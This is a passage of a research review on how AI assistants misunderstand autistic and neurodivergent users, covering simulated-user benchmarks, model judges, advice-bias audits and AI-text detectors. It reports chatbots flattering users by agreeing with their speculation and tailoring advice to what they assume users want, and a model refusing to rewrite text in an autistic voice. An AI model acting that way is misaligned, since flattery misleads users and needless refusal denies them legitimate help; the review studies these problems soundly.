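The same study shows how testing people with only one partner can mislead. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because GPT-4o was the only partner, the gap does not show that the second group communicates badly. A study that found autistic users did worse than non-autistic users with a single assistant would have the same limitation, as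 does assessing autistic people only through conversations with a non-autistic clinician.

### Simulated users are easier than people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, across all 165 tasks of the original benchmark. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The simulated users were far more polite and wordy than the people. GPT-4o used polite language in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Simulated users also gave more of the necessary details at once and were less likely to make accusations when the agent failed.

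The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were about twice as likely as people to be polite or to ask a question in a given message. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were with people, but made the hardest tasks look harder. Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, and extreme results tend to be less extreme on a second try, whoever is playing the user.

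The score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and got success rates from 67 to 76 per cent, so a developer could gain up to nine points by changing only the simulated customer.

Evaluators have started to score the simulated users for realism. Zhou and colleagues count how often a behaviour occurs among simulated users (M) and among people (H), then calculate

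similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages and people in 7.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 67. The researchers combine many such scores into an index, along with measures of how well simulated users match people's success rates and ratings. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Later models have done somewhat better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports about 80 on a version of the index for a model trained to play users, and 76.7 for GPT-5.5. Style is still the weak point, at 62, while the scores for giving information and reacting to errors reach 92.

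In this formula, H is an average over everyone. If autistic users asked for clarification three times as often as the average person, a simulated user that copied them perfectly would score 50 for that behaviour, while one that asked as often as the average person would score 100. The index is a reasonable way to check whether a simulated crowd resembles a real one, but it would be a bad way to choose a simulated autistic user. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no single kind of human user" and want future tests to compare groups. Neither they nor Seshadri and colleagues compared people by neurotype.

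### Awkward users

Other researchers deliberately make the user difficult. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users who ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, lose their temper, or send incomplete messages. The researchers repeated each conversation until the user had given all the necessary information, so missing facts can't explain the agents' failures. The table gives success rates for some of the agents in a test of booking trains, hotels and restaurants.

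| Agent | Cooperative user | Off-subject user | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8% | 57.3% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3% | 27.2% | 26.1% |

Success fell most with users who strayed from the subject, by an average of 29 per cent across five agents and two benchmarks. Qwen3-30b lost almost half its successes with these users, while GPT-4.1-mini was barely affected. These models are now old, and current ones may do better, but the researchers varied both the user and the agent, so the comparison still shows that the difficulty cannot lie in the user alone.

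Shim and colleagues call all four kinds of user "non-collaborative", including one who writes "Book train, 2" instead of a full sentence. That label is questionable, because more than a quarter of the human messages in Zhou and colleagues' study were short, and Clark's work on common ground suggests that people keep messages short because it usually saves both sides effort. Shim and colleagues also mix very brief messages with ones cut off mid-word, so their results can't isolate the effect of brevity. They make no claim about neurodivergent people, and it would be a mistake to treat these four kinds of user as representing them.

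Shim and colleagues also showed that the agent can do some of the adapting. A small model that they trained only on conversations with cooperative users succeeded with those users 92 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent of the time with users who sent incomplete messages. After they trained it on a mixture that included difficult users, its success rate rose to 94 per cent with cooperative users and 78 per cent with those who sent incomplete messages.

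A simpler way to vary the user is to give the model a persona, a short description of the person it is to play. Barres and colleagues' "Hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is overwhelmed by technology and shares information only when asked, while their "Easy" persona is a 41-year-old office administrator. Agents did better with the administrator, as expected, but with no persona they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. The stereotype of the older user who struggles with technology also needs checking against real people. Among the speakers of Standard American English in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent did slightly better with people over 55 than with people under 35, although those tasks involved shopping rather than fixing a phone.

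### Can a model play an autistic user?

The evidence so far is discouraging for evaluators who want to include autistic users by telling a model to play one. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a vague storyteller. One listed personality traits and example phrases. The other, written by a sociolinguist, set rates for habits such as hedging, asking questions and using filler words. The study then measured how often two conversations by the same character were more alike in style than two by different characters, where 50 per cent is chance. Personality descriptions scored close to chance. Specified habits did moderately better for most models, though some of the users still sounded unnatural.

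A label such as "autistic" is even less specific than those descriptions. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) tested models that rewrote the same texts once as an autistic person and once as a neurotypical person, producing 13,274 pairs. The two versions had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means identical, and were much closer to each other than either was to the original. Some similarity is expected, since both versions rewrite the same text. But if rewriting changes the text more than the choice of neurotype does, an evaluator who uses such a persona is mostly testing how the model rewrites.

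Models do better when they have real information about a person. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles*, gave models written interviews with 26 Italian adults, then had the models answer autism and ADHD questionnaires as each person. GPT-4o's answers were off by a quarter of the scale on average, compared with 45 per cent for random answers. It did no better than chance on questions about attention to detail, which is central to many accounts of autism. On one of the two autism questionnaires, it was also least accurate for the people with the strongest traits. Even a model that predicts someone's questionnaire answers may fail to predict how that person would word a question about a spreadsheet.

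*TD-DPO* (2026) comes closer to conversation by having models play autistic children talking to a doctor, based on 29 recorded dialogues with eight children in China. The models did best when given a description of the child and samples of the child's speech, but even then they scored only 44 per cent on the automatic measures of likeness.

Chiappone and colleagues cite a warning by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that models tend to portray a group as outsiders see it and to flatten the differences within it. This would be a particularly bad fault in a test of double empathy, because if the simulated autistic user is a non-autistic idea of an autistic person, an assistant that shares that idea will easily understand the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) at least reports how faithfully the simulated user kept to its persona separately from the assistant's score.

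### Judges with tastes of their own

Many evaluations use a model as the final judge, and these models strongly favour some styles over others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges also favoured the English answer when the two answers were in different languages.

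It isn't clear which users the judge's preference for formatting hurts. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) reports that some neurodivergent users complain of dense, indirect paragraphs, and they may prefer bullet points too. But the judge favors formatted answers regardless of the reader, so it would give the same marks if the user had asked for plain prose and found bullet points hard to follow.

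Model judges also tend to overrate how a conversation felt to the user. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more humanlike than the participants did, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic score was no closer to participants' opinions. Participants considered the task at least partly successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it had marked as passes. The participants were not always right, since they couldn't see the database and may have been satisfied with the wrong booking. But neither a database check nor a model judge can replace asking the user.

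Preference ratings come from people. On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The advantage over a rubric is that the voter wrote the request and knows what it meant. An autistic visitor who wanted the reason for something can vote for the model that gave it. But the ranking combines everyone's votes. If 95 voters in 100 like a softened answer and five want a blunt one, the model that softens its answers wins easily, and its rank doesn't show that it failed the same five people every time. When developers pay raters to compare answers to other people's requests, the raters also lack the writer's knowledge of what the request meant.

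### Asking what the user meant

Assistants ask too few questions when a message is unclear. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) compared conversation records and found that models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which cites earlier work with a similar result, describes models as carrying on as if common ground already existed. Williams and colleagues attribute misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to the same error.

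Asking more clarifying questions would not prevent every misunderstanding. *Is That Clear?* warns that people who have answered one may feel better understood and so check the assistant's answer less carefully, even when it is still wrong. An evaluator who asks users only whether they felt understood could then score the assistant well despite a misunderstanding that nobody noticed. The question itself can also be unclear. "Could you tell me a bit more about what you're looking for?" is little help to someone who believes they have just said it.

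*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether the two sides come to understand each other. A person and a model solve a puzzle together, one as the helper who has the information and the other as the worker who acts on it. Either partner can take either role. The task is similar to the tangram tasks in the human studies, and the benchmark records what both partners do. Its designers expect successful pairs to settle on names for the pieces much as two people would. Whether this expectation suits autistic participants needs to be tested, but there is some reason for optimism, since autistic, non-autistic and mixed pairs all became more efficient with practice in the figure-ordering study. However, a pair that reached the right answer by spelling everything out each time might appear to have no common ground.

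Developers also tell their models in writing how to interpret people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of its examples, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, tells its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as the wording, and to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against those of asking.

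These defaults are sensible, and they let the model adjust to the person. But "too literal" here means more literal than most users would want. Someone who asks for a word and wants only one gets a list, and an evaluator who grades by the same rule will rate the list as the better answer. The rule about weighing downsides is more useful to the person who typed "Why?" about the spreadsheet. An assistant can give its reason first, then offer an alternative in case the question was an objection. That adds a sentence to the reply, while a wrong guess either way would take the user at least one more turn to correct.

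## What is known of misunderstanding between AI assistants and neurodivergent users

To find out whether an assistant misread a question such as "Why?", researchers have to ask the person what they meant. Empathic accuracy studies ask the people on film what they were thinking, but most research on AI and autistic people has no such step. Some studies measure bias, usually by checking whether a model's answers change when the prompt mentions autism, and others collect users' opinions. Neither method measures understanding, because a model can interpret a question correctly and still give a patronising answer, and users can be delighted with an assistant that misunderstood them.

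### Advice that changes when the user mentions autism

The most detailed evidence of bias concerns advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put everyday dilemmas to six models, sometimes adding that the user was autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes documented in earlier research, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, a tired user asks whether to accept coworkers' invitation to go out for drinks or go home and rest. The six models then wrote variations, for a total of 120 versions of each dilemma.

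If advice changes when a user mentions autism, a stereotype may not be the reason. A dilemma can detect a stereotype only if the stereotypical trait itself affects the advice, so the researchers first validated the dilemmas with prompts in which the user claimed either the trait or its opposite, for example "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". The trait affected the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The researchers then compared prompts that disclosed autism with prompts that didn't. The experiment produced about 345,000 responses in total.

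Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations, and the changes were concentrated in four dilemmas. The researchers measured each change by dividing the difference between the two rates by the larger rate.

| Dilemma | Advice that disclosure made more common | Size of the change in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Go out with coworkers or rest? | Rest | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Suggest a favourite film or try a new one? | The favourite | 0.33 to 0.73 |
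| Go on a date or stay home? | Stay home | Up to 0.40 |
| Confront a rude stranger or let it go? | Let it go | Up to 0.20 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, advising users to decline the invitation in 892 of 1,200 responses when they disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 when they didn't. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. It hardly affected advice on the dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

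The measure exaggerates changes in advice that is rarely given. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent would score 0.75, nearly as much as Claude's rise from about 16 to 74 per cent. The effects in these four dilemmas were small to medium on phi, a more conventional scale, with a maximum of about 0.59. On that scale, 0 means that disclosure made no difference and 1 means that it completely determined the answer.

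Stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. If models treated "autistic" as a synonym for "obsessive", disclosing autism should have had the most effect in the same versions of a dilemma where the word "obsessive" had the most effect. This was roughly true for some models in the film dilemma, but the link was weak in the confrontation and dating dilemmas. A model might advise an autistic user to walk away from a rude stranger because it associates autism with danger or with vulnerability. Wohn and colleagues suspect a general preference for caution, along with a tendency to tell users what the model assumes they want to hear.

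The audit measured bias rather than understanding. Its dilemmas did not come from real users, so the models had no one's wishes to get right or wrong. The models also had to choose one of two options, when an assistant would normally discuss both. Some change in advice is reasonable, since people who mention their autism presumably expect it to affect the answer. Accepting the coworkers' invitation might be more tiring for many autistic people, but a fivefold increase in advice to decline is hard to defend on that basis.

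### What autistic people made of the advice

The same researchers interviewed 11 autistic adults and showed each of them three charts of the audit's results and three pairs of replies written with and without disclosure. Opinions differed sharply. One participant was furious at a reply that discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person", while another thought it "kind of makes sense". A third said of the cautious advice, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A fourth welcomed caution because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout".

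Some participants approved of a cautious reply in one situation and found another such reply patronising. This makes the advice hard to score, because marking every cautious reply as biased would penalise an assistant for giving some autistic users what they want, and rewarding caution would favour replies that others don't want.

Participants mostly liked the more specific and direct style of the replies to autistic users, but some found it cold or clinical. One said the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". These are opinions about examples the researchers had picked, and two of the harshest critics said they never used chatbots. Still, the interviews show, as the audit could not, that the same change in advice can help one person and insult another.

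Most of the 11 participants, including some who had disliked the examples, said they would tell a chatbot they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people. The one who would not was worried that disclosure might change the style of the replies. Several preferred to describe the relevant trait or need, since "I am autistic" does not specify which of many traits matter. Wohn and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues, in which some autistic users felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice, while others feared stigma or a data leak.

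One participant suggested asking the same question with and without disclosure and comparing the answers. This is an advantage of talking to a chatbot, because the user can open a new conversation, provided the chatbot doesn't remember the last one. An autistic employee who tells a supervisor about their diagnosis can't take it back to see how the supervisor would otherwise have treated them.

### Which speaker has to change

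People also ask chatbots to explain what went wrong between them and someone else, and the answer may depend on whose communication style the model treats as normal. Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, tested this with 300 two-message dialogues written by GPT-4o and revised by an autistic co-author and two autistic advisers. The second speaker is always literal or blunt. In one dialogue, the first speaker says a man's words cut like a knife, and the second asks whether anyone is bleeding.

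The researchers then asked GPT-4o, in the role of a "communication expert", whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to improve. They repeated the question with a note that one speaker was autistic, with an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both. The table shows how often the answer was that only the literal or blunt speaker needed to improve.

| Addition to the prompt | Indirect requests | Figures of speech | Blunt remarks |
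|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both additions | 12% | 1% | 53% |

Most of the remaining answers were "neither". GPT-4o hardly ever blamed the first speaker, and it chose "both" in at most a few cases, whatever the prompt. Even when it had identified the literal speaker as probably autistic, it usually did not suggest that the other person speak more plainly. Sometimes it treated the note about autism as a reason to fault the literal speaker, arguing that the first speaker might be the autistic one and need a fuller answer.

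Haroon and colleagues see these results as bias against autistic communication. They are probably right about the figures of speech, but some of the other dialogues are less clear. In one, a person is thinking of taking up photography, and the other speaker replies that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. Many autistic people would also find that unkind. The literal speaker also always spoke second, so a tendency to blame whoever replies would produce the same results. Swapping the roles, or including dialogues between two literal speakers, would have helped separate these explanations.

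The question of who should improve has no correct answer, so the percentages measure the model's opinion. Its explanations come closer to a test of understanding. GPT-4o sometimes described the literal replies as sarcasm, deliberate jokes or "purposeful deflection", although the researchers had designed them to be sincere. The supervisor made the same mistake over "Why?". The researchers do not report how often GPT-4o made it.

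The answers that look least biased can overlook a real misunderstanding. With both additions to the prompt, GPT-4o said that neither speaker needed to improve in nearly all the dialogues with figures of speech. This is kinder, but someone who responds to a figure of speech by asking whether anyone is bleeding has misunderstood it, and telling both people that they communicated well will not help them repair the misunderstanding. On a two-sided reading, either a plainer phrase or a quick check would have prevented the trouble. GPT-4o could have expressed this by choosing "both", but it never did so for these dialogues.

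### Simulated students who need help

In another study, a related model put the work of adapting on the non-autistic side. For *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students with an afternoon to finish a group assignment. One of the four was autistic, and the others knew it. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times, giving each student the autistic role in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, they asked the two simulated students involved a set of questions.

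| Answer after a conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic student | Non-autistic student | Autistic student |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the other differently because of their neurotype | 77% | 39% |
| Had difficulties because of the other's neurotype | 35% | 76% |

When the question did not mention neurotype, non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58 per cent of conversations with autistic students and 43 per cent of those with non-autistic students. In their explanations, they described patience, reassurance and regular check-ins as what autistic people need. The autistic students appeared grateful for this. They rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 and hardly noticed being treated differently, although the non-autistic students said they had treated them differently in most conversations.

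Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent. Its account is one-sided, since it treats autism as the cause of the trouble and makes non-autistic people responsible for fixing it. By contrast, GPT-4o usually judged that the literal speaker in the dialogues was the one who should improve. Labelling may explain the difference, since the simulated students had information about who was autistic, while GPT-4o judged most harshly when the prompt did not mention autism. But the two studies also used different models and tasks.

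The simulation is a study of how a model portrays autism, and it can't show whether anyone understood anyone. A single model wrote every part, so there were no two minds with different assumptions. Each group had only one autistic member, so the researchers never saw how the model would portray two autistic students working together. Some of the questions were also leading, since they asked whether difficulties arose because the other person was autistic. The neutral question gives better evidence, but 43 per cent is a high rate of difficulty for non-autistic students planning an essay, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini readily reports problems when asked about them.

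### Mistaking people for machines

Autistic people sometimes report being accused of using AI to write things they wrote themselves. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether software makes this mistake more often with autistic writers. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism forums as AI-generated, and 1.5 per cent of the others.

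The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter. When the researchers cut about 33,000 of the longer posts to exactly 300 words, the detector flagged 1.7 per cent of those from autism forums and 1.2 per cent of the others, a difference of about five posts in every thousand. After adjustment for features such as word length, the odds of being flagged were 50 per cent higher for posts from autism forums. Even this small difference could matter to a student who submits dozens of assignments and has to defend one against a charge of cheating.

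Posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others, which doesn't support the usual explanation that autistic writing is formulaic and therefore predictable, like a language model's. The topics were not closely matched, so the detector may have been reacting to the subject and not the style. The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. Results from a detector built to recognise GPT-2 are weak evidence about the detectors that schools use now. The study measured classification errors, which can harm people but don't involve understanding what they meant.

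A small part of *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* comes closer to testing comprehension. It compared how ten small models and two autistic adults judged whether sentences from Reddit were hostile to autistic people. Whether a sentence is hostile can depend on who wrote it, since a joke among autistic people may read as an insult from anyone else. On 15 sentences examined closely, the autistic readers' labels differed systematically from the models' because the readers knew their own community. But the researchers had chosen sentences on which the two readers disagreed at first, so they were hard for people too. The researchers also didn't ask the original writers what they meant.

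### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and all the models in the advice audit. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* tested two later models, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have also since been overtaken. Its scope is broader than that of the other studies, with made-up users who include one with ADHD, one with dyslexia, and one with both autism and ADHD. The models answered 24 questions in three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of the user, and with the profile plus explicit instructions, one of which was not to advise users to mask. Two model judges then scored how strongly each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

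The profile alone made almost no difference. Claude's average score went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. With the instructions, the scores improved to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will infer what an autistic user needs from a description of that user. But the improvement mainly shows that the models followed the instructions, since the judges were scoring what the prompt had forbidden.

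The improved replies also may not show better understanding. One simulated user says their boss keeps telling them to "read the room", and asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without instructions, both models gave practical tips for meetings. With instructions, both told the user that they didn't need to act normal, and offered ways to work out what the boss wanted. Many autistic people would prefer the second answer because masking can be harmful. But someone who has weighed that harm and needs to keep the job might feel that the assistant had ignored the question. Milton complained of empathisers who overrule autistic people's own account of what they want, and an assistant with a rule against masking could do the same.

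The profile and instructions also changed the style of the replies. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per reply to less than one every two replies. With the full instructions, replies were about a fifth longer, had two more headings on average, and typically contained an emoji. Some of this matches what autistic interviewees said they liked, but one had asked for more concise answers. The main results combine all four profiles, so they don't show whether the longer replies suited the user with ADHD but gave the user with dyslexia more to read. No neurodivergent person rated the replies.

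The benchmark provides even weaker evidence on whether models refuse neurodivergent users too readily. It scored refusals and talking down to users, and both appeared rare, but the two judges agreed so poorly that the researchers treat these scores as exploratory. *Algorithmic Fragility* reports that an older model, Mistral NeMo, returned a blank when asked to rewrite a post in an autistic voice but produced the neurotypical version. The paper attributes this to safety training, but it also reports an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1 between the model's two versions, which is hard to explain if one was blank and the other was a full sentence.

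### What users say works better than with people

Autistic users' own accounts are more favourable than the audits. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, 2026) collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini to filter the posts for relevance, and the lead researcher then sorted their content into themes, leaving out posts about somebody else's experience.

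Much of the praise is for things that a human partner finds hard to provide. One person liked not having to mask, because ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Others used it to talk through difficult emotions to avoid wearing out the people they loved. Another user typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, asked for help, and reported getting it. An assistant also doesn't snap at the third request for clarification, which would matter to the Specialisterne writer who needs several rounds of questions to take in instructions.

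In other posts, users describe something closer to being understood. One said that ChatGPT made "the rambles of my autistic brain" make sense. Another joked that either ChatGPT was autistic or they were really an AI. These users could judge whether the answer matched what they had meant, but the study did not check this, and it can't show how common such successes are. People who post about ChatGPT are probably more enthusiastic, or angrier, than those who use it without posting or gave up on it.

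A 2024 study by Jang and colleagues gives the comparison with people some support. According to Wohn and colleagues, autistic participants who wanted advice about communication at work preferred a chatbot to a human adviser, partly for its structured answers and earnest tone. Practitioners who reviewed the advice thought that some of it was misleading or harmful, and that it often assumed a neurotypical point of view. Some participants also noticed that the chatbot drew wrong conclusions about them. The participants and the practitioners could both be right, because advice can be wrong even when it is pleasant and easy to follow.

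### When users misread the model

A user can also misunderstand an assistant, most obviously by taking its agreement as evidence. Chatbots tend to agree with what people tell them, and a person who reads replies literally may not allow for this. Ma and colleagues found a user who had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism and concluded "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. They may well have been right, but another user warned that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you", and a third had persuaded it to describe itself as "autism-adjacent".

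The researchers argue that this agreeableness is especially risky for people who interpret language literally, because their own speculation looks like a fact when the chatbot repeats it as a statement. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They had no non-autistic comparison group, and non-autistic people believe flattering chatbots too. Their best examples of the danger come from autistic users who had spotted it and were warning others.

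An assistant's explanations can mislead more subtly. When participants in the advice study first saw charts of how disclosing autism changed the model's recommendations, many assumed that the model's reasoning was biased or condescending. Several judged it less harshly after reading the model's stated reason. One had expected condescension and was surprised to find concern for the autistic person's comfort. But a model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the recommendation. Someone who reads a single considerate reply also cannot tell that the model gives the same advice to most people who mention autism.

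### Rewriting one's words

Autistic users also use ChatGPT to communicate with other people, either to soften what they write or to find hidden meaning in what they receive. One said they used it "to sound less like an AI", which is sad to read alongside the detector study, because a good detector should flag text that ChatGPT has rewritten.

Ma and colleagues give an example of the softening. A user wanted to tell a colleague that they had written three times in a week and received only vague replies while their own users were furious. ChatGPT produced a calm message saying that the user's part of the system was working and asking the colleague to take the lead. The lines quoted in the paper leave out both the earlier messages and the furious users. The new version is more likely to get a civil answer, but the colleague may not realise that the matter is urgent.

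One person asked ChatGPT to help them recognise manipulation in other people's messages. The model has only the text and, usually, one side's account of what led up to it, so it can only guess at the sender's intention, with less information than the user has. No one checked its interpretations with the senders.

Some users came to regret the help. One autistic user found they could no longer send an email without running it through ChatGPT first, and called this "the ultimate masking" because it felt as if algorithms were dealing with people through them. If their colleagues found the emails easy to understand, a study of those conversations would count them as successful and miss the user's dependence and masking.

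### Tools built for the purpose

Developers have built more specialised aids. TwIPS, a messaging app from two of the researchers behind the GPT-4o dialogues, helps autistic people to interpret the tone of messages and convey their own. LaMPost, a 2022 prototype, helped adults with dyslexia to write emails. Users were interested, but the language models of the time were not good enough. Park and colleagues describe a system for autistic children who speak little or not at all, a group that research on double empathy has largely left out. In home trials, it eased the pressure on parents to lead the conversation and made talking together more enjoyable for the children.

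Most such tools ask the autistic person to adapt, or do the adapting for them. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) instead coaches the neurotypical person. In the study, 30 neurotypical adults chatted with Alex, a simulated autistic partner who expects pizza on Fridays and has just learned that dinner is Thai food. Half also saw Alex's stress level on a bar, explanations of what Alex might be feeling, and suggestions for what to say.

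Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with two statements, including that autistic people could end most communication problems by adapting to ordinary social norms. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among those with coaching and rose by 0.30 among those without. The rise is worrying if it is real, because practising with a simulated autistic person without coaching could leave people more inclined to blame autistic people for communication problems. Each group had only 15 people, so the study needs repeating.

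Tang and colleagues also report that the coached group finished in 37 per cent fewer turns, but the medians they give, 8 turns with coaching and 11 without, show a reduction of 27 per cent. Coaching made the conversations shorter, but Alex ended up about equally stressed in both groups.

A larger problem is that no autistic person took part. GPT-4o-mini generated both Alex's responses and the explanations of Alex's feelings. The same model portrayed autistic students as grateful and dependent in the simulated group assignments. Participants may have learned to get along with a language model's portrayal of an autistic person. To find out whether they also learned to understand autistic people, the researchers would need to have them interact with autistic people.

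## Whether the idea carries over to a person and a model

Milton described a problem between two people. Researchers who apply his idea to AI have mostly studied how models portray or advise autistic people, which doesn't settle whether the problem can arise between a user and an assistant. Park and colleagues come closest to saying that it can. They want developers to use the idea when designing language models, partly because these models learn mostly from text by non-autistic people and so over-represent non-autistic points of view. But they add that language models have no empathy or social cognition, and they offer the idea only as an aid to design.

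The argument for going further has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two parties understand each other only if they share assumptions about what is worth saying and why.
2. An assistant gets its assumptions mostly from the majority's writing and the majority's ratings of its answers.
3. Autistic people, and other people who communicate in minority ways, often start from different assumptions.
4. So when an assistant and such a user misunderstand each other, the breakdown belongs to the pair.

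### Do the premises hold?

The premise about shared assumptions is too strong, although relevance theory supports it. Shared assumptions make understanding easier, but a speaker can sometimes do without them by adding a few words. In one of the dialogues that Haroon and colleagues wrote with autistic advisers, someone asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and gets the answer "Yes, I checked." That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the job is done, but it doesn't help someone who wants to go to the concert. An assistant that replied "Yes, and there are 40 left" would satisfy either person without knowing which of them had asked.

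The premise about majority writing is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* argues that this step builds majority norms into the model. In its experiment, rewrites in a neurotypical voice kept slightly more of the original wording than rewrites in an autistic voice (a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both were equally close to the original in meaning. The experiment compared different small models, not one model before and after preference training, so it can't show that this training caused the difference.

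It is also unclear whether an assistant shares the habits of the neurotypical majority. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on the advice that models give, suggests that safety training encourages models to validate people, hedge and avoid harm. It cites a study of everyday dilemmas in which each model took a consistent moral position, but the positions differed between models and none was tied to the norms of a particular community. Few neurotypical people would apologise for a spreadsheet layout because somebody asked "Why?", as an assistant might. If non-autistic users find that apology just as odd as autistic users do, the failure is the assistant's alone.

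An assistant has also learned from a lot of writing by autistic people, since its training text comes largely from the internet. A current assistant can explain that "Why?" may be either a plain question or an objection. When it guesses wrong, it probably has the user's assumptions, which the supervisor lacked, but applies a poor default. That is easier to fix than a lack of those assumptions.

The premise about minority communicators is safer when it refers to particular habits rather than whole neurotypes. Cheang and colleagues mention research in the general population that links similarity in autistic traits to better friendships, so how well two people get on seems to be a matter of degree, even among people without a diagnosis. Many non-autistic people also type a bare "Why?" If an assistant misreads everyone who does, the cause may still be the combination of their habit and the assistant's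 habits, but neurotype explains the misreading only to the extent that autistic people have the habit more often.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises give evaluators a good reason to look for two-sided failures, but before assuming that a failure is two-sided, an evaluator would still have to check how the user and the assistant each do with others. Testing the user with several assistants may not be enough, because if the assistants all learned similar habits, the user will have the same trouble with each one and seem to be at fault.

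### Where a model differs from a person

The human evidence is a weak basis for the comparison. The large replication by Crompton and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information mixed and matched chains passed on, and the results on rapport are inconsistent. In one of the more favourable studies, *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) had 143 adults build towers in groups of four. All-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendly than mixed groups did. Autistic people reported lower rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, while non-autistic people's rapport was similar in both kinds of group. A mismatch may therefore be unpleasant for only one side.

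A mismatch could exist between users and assistants even if none existed between people, or the reverse. Two people in a mixed pair may do well because both adapt as they talk, but an assistant might adapt more or less than a person would, so only experiments with assistants can settle whether they and their users are mismatched.

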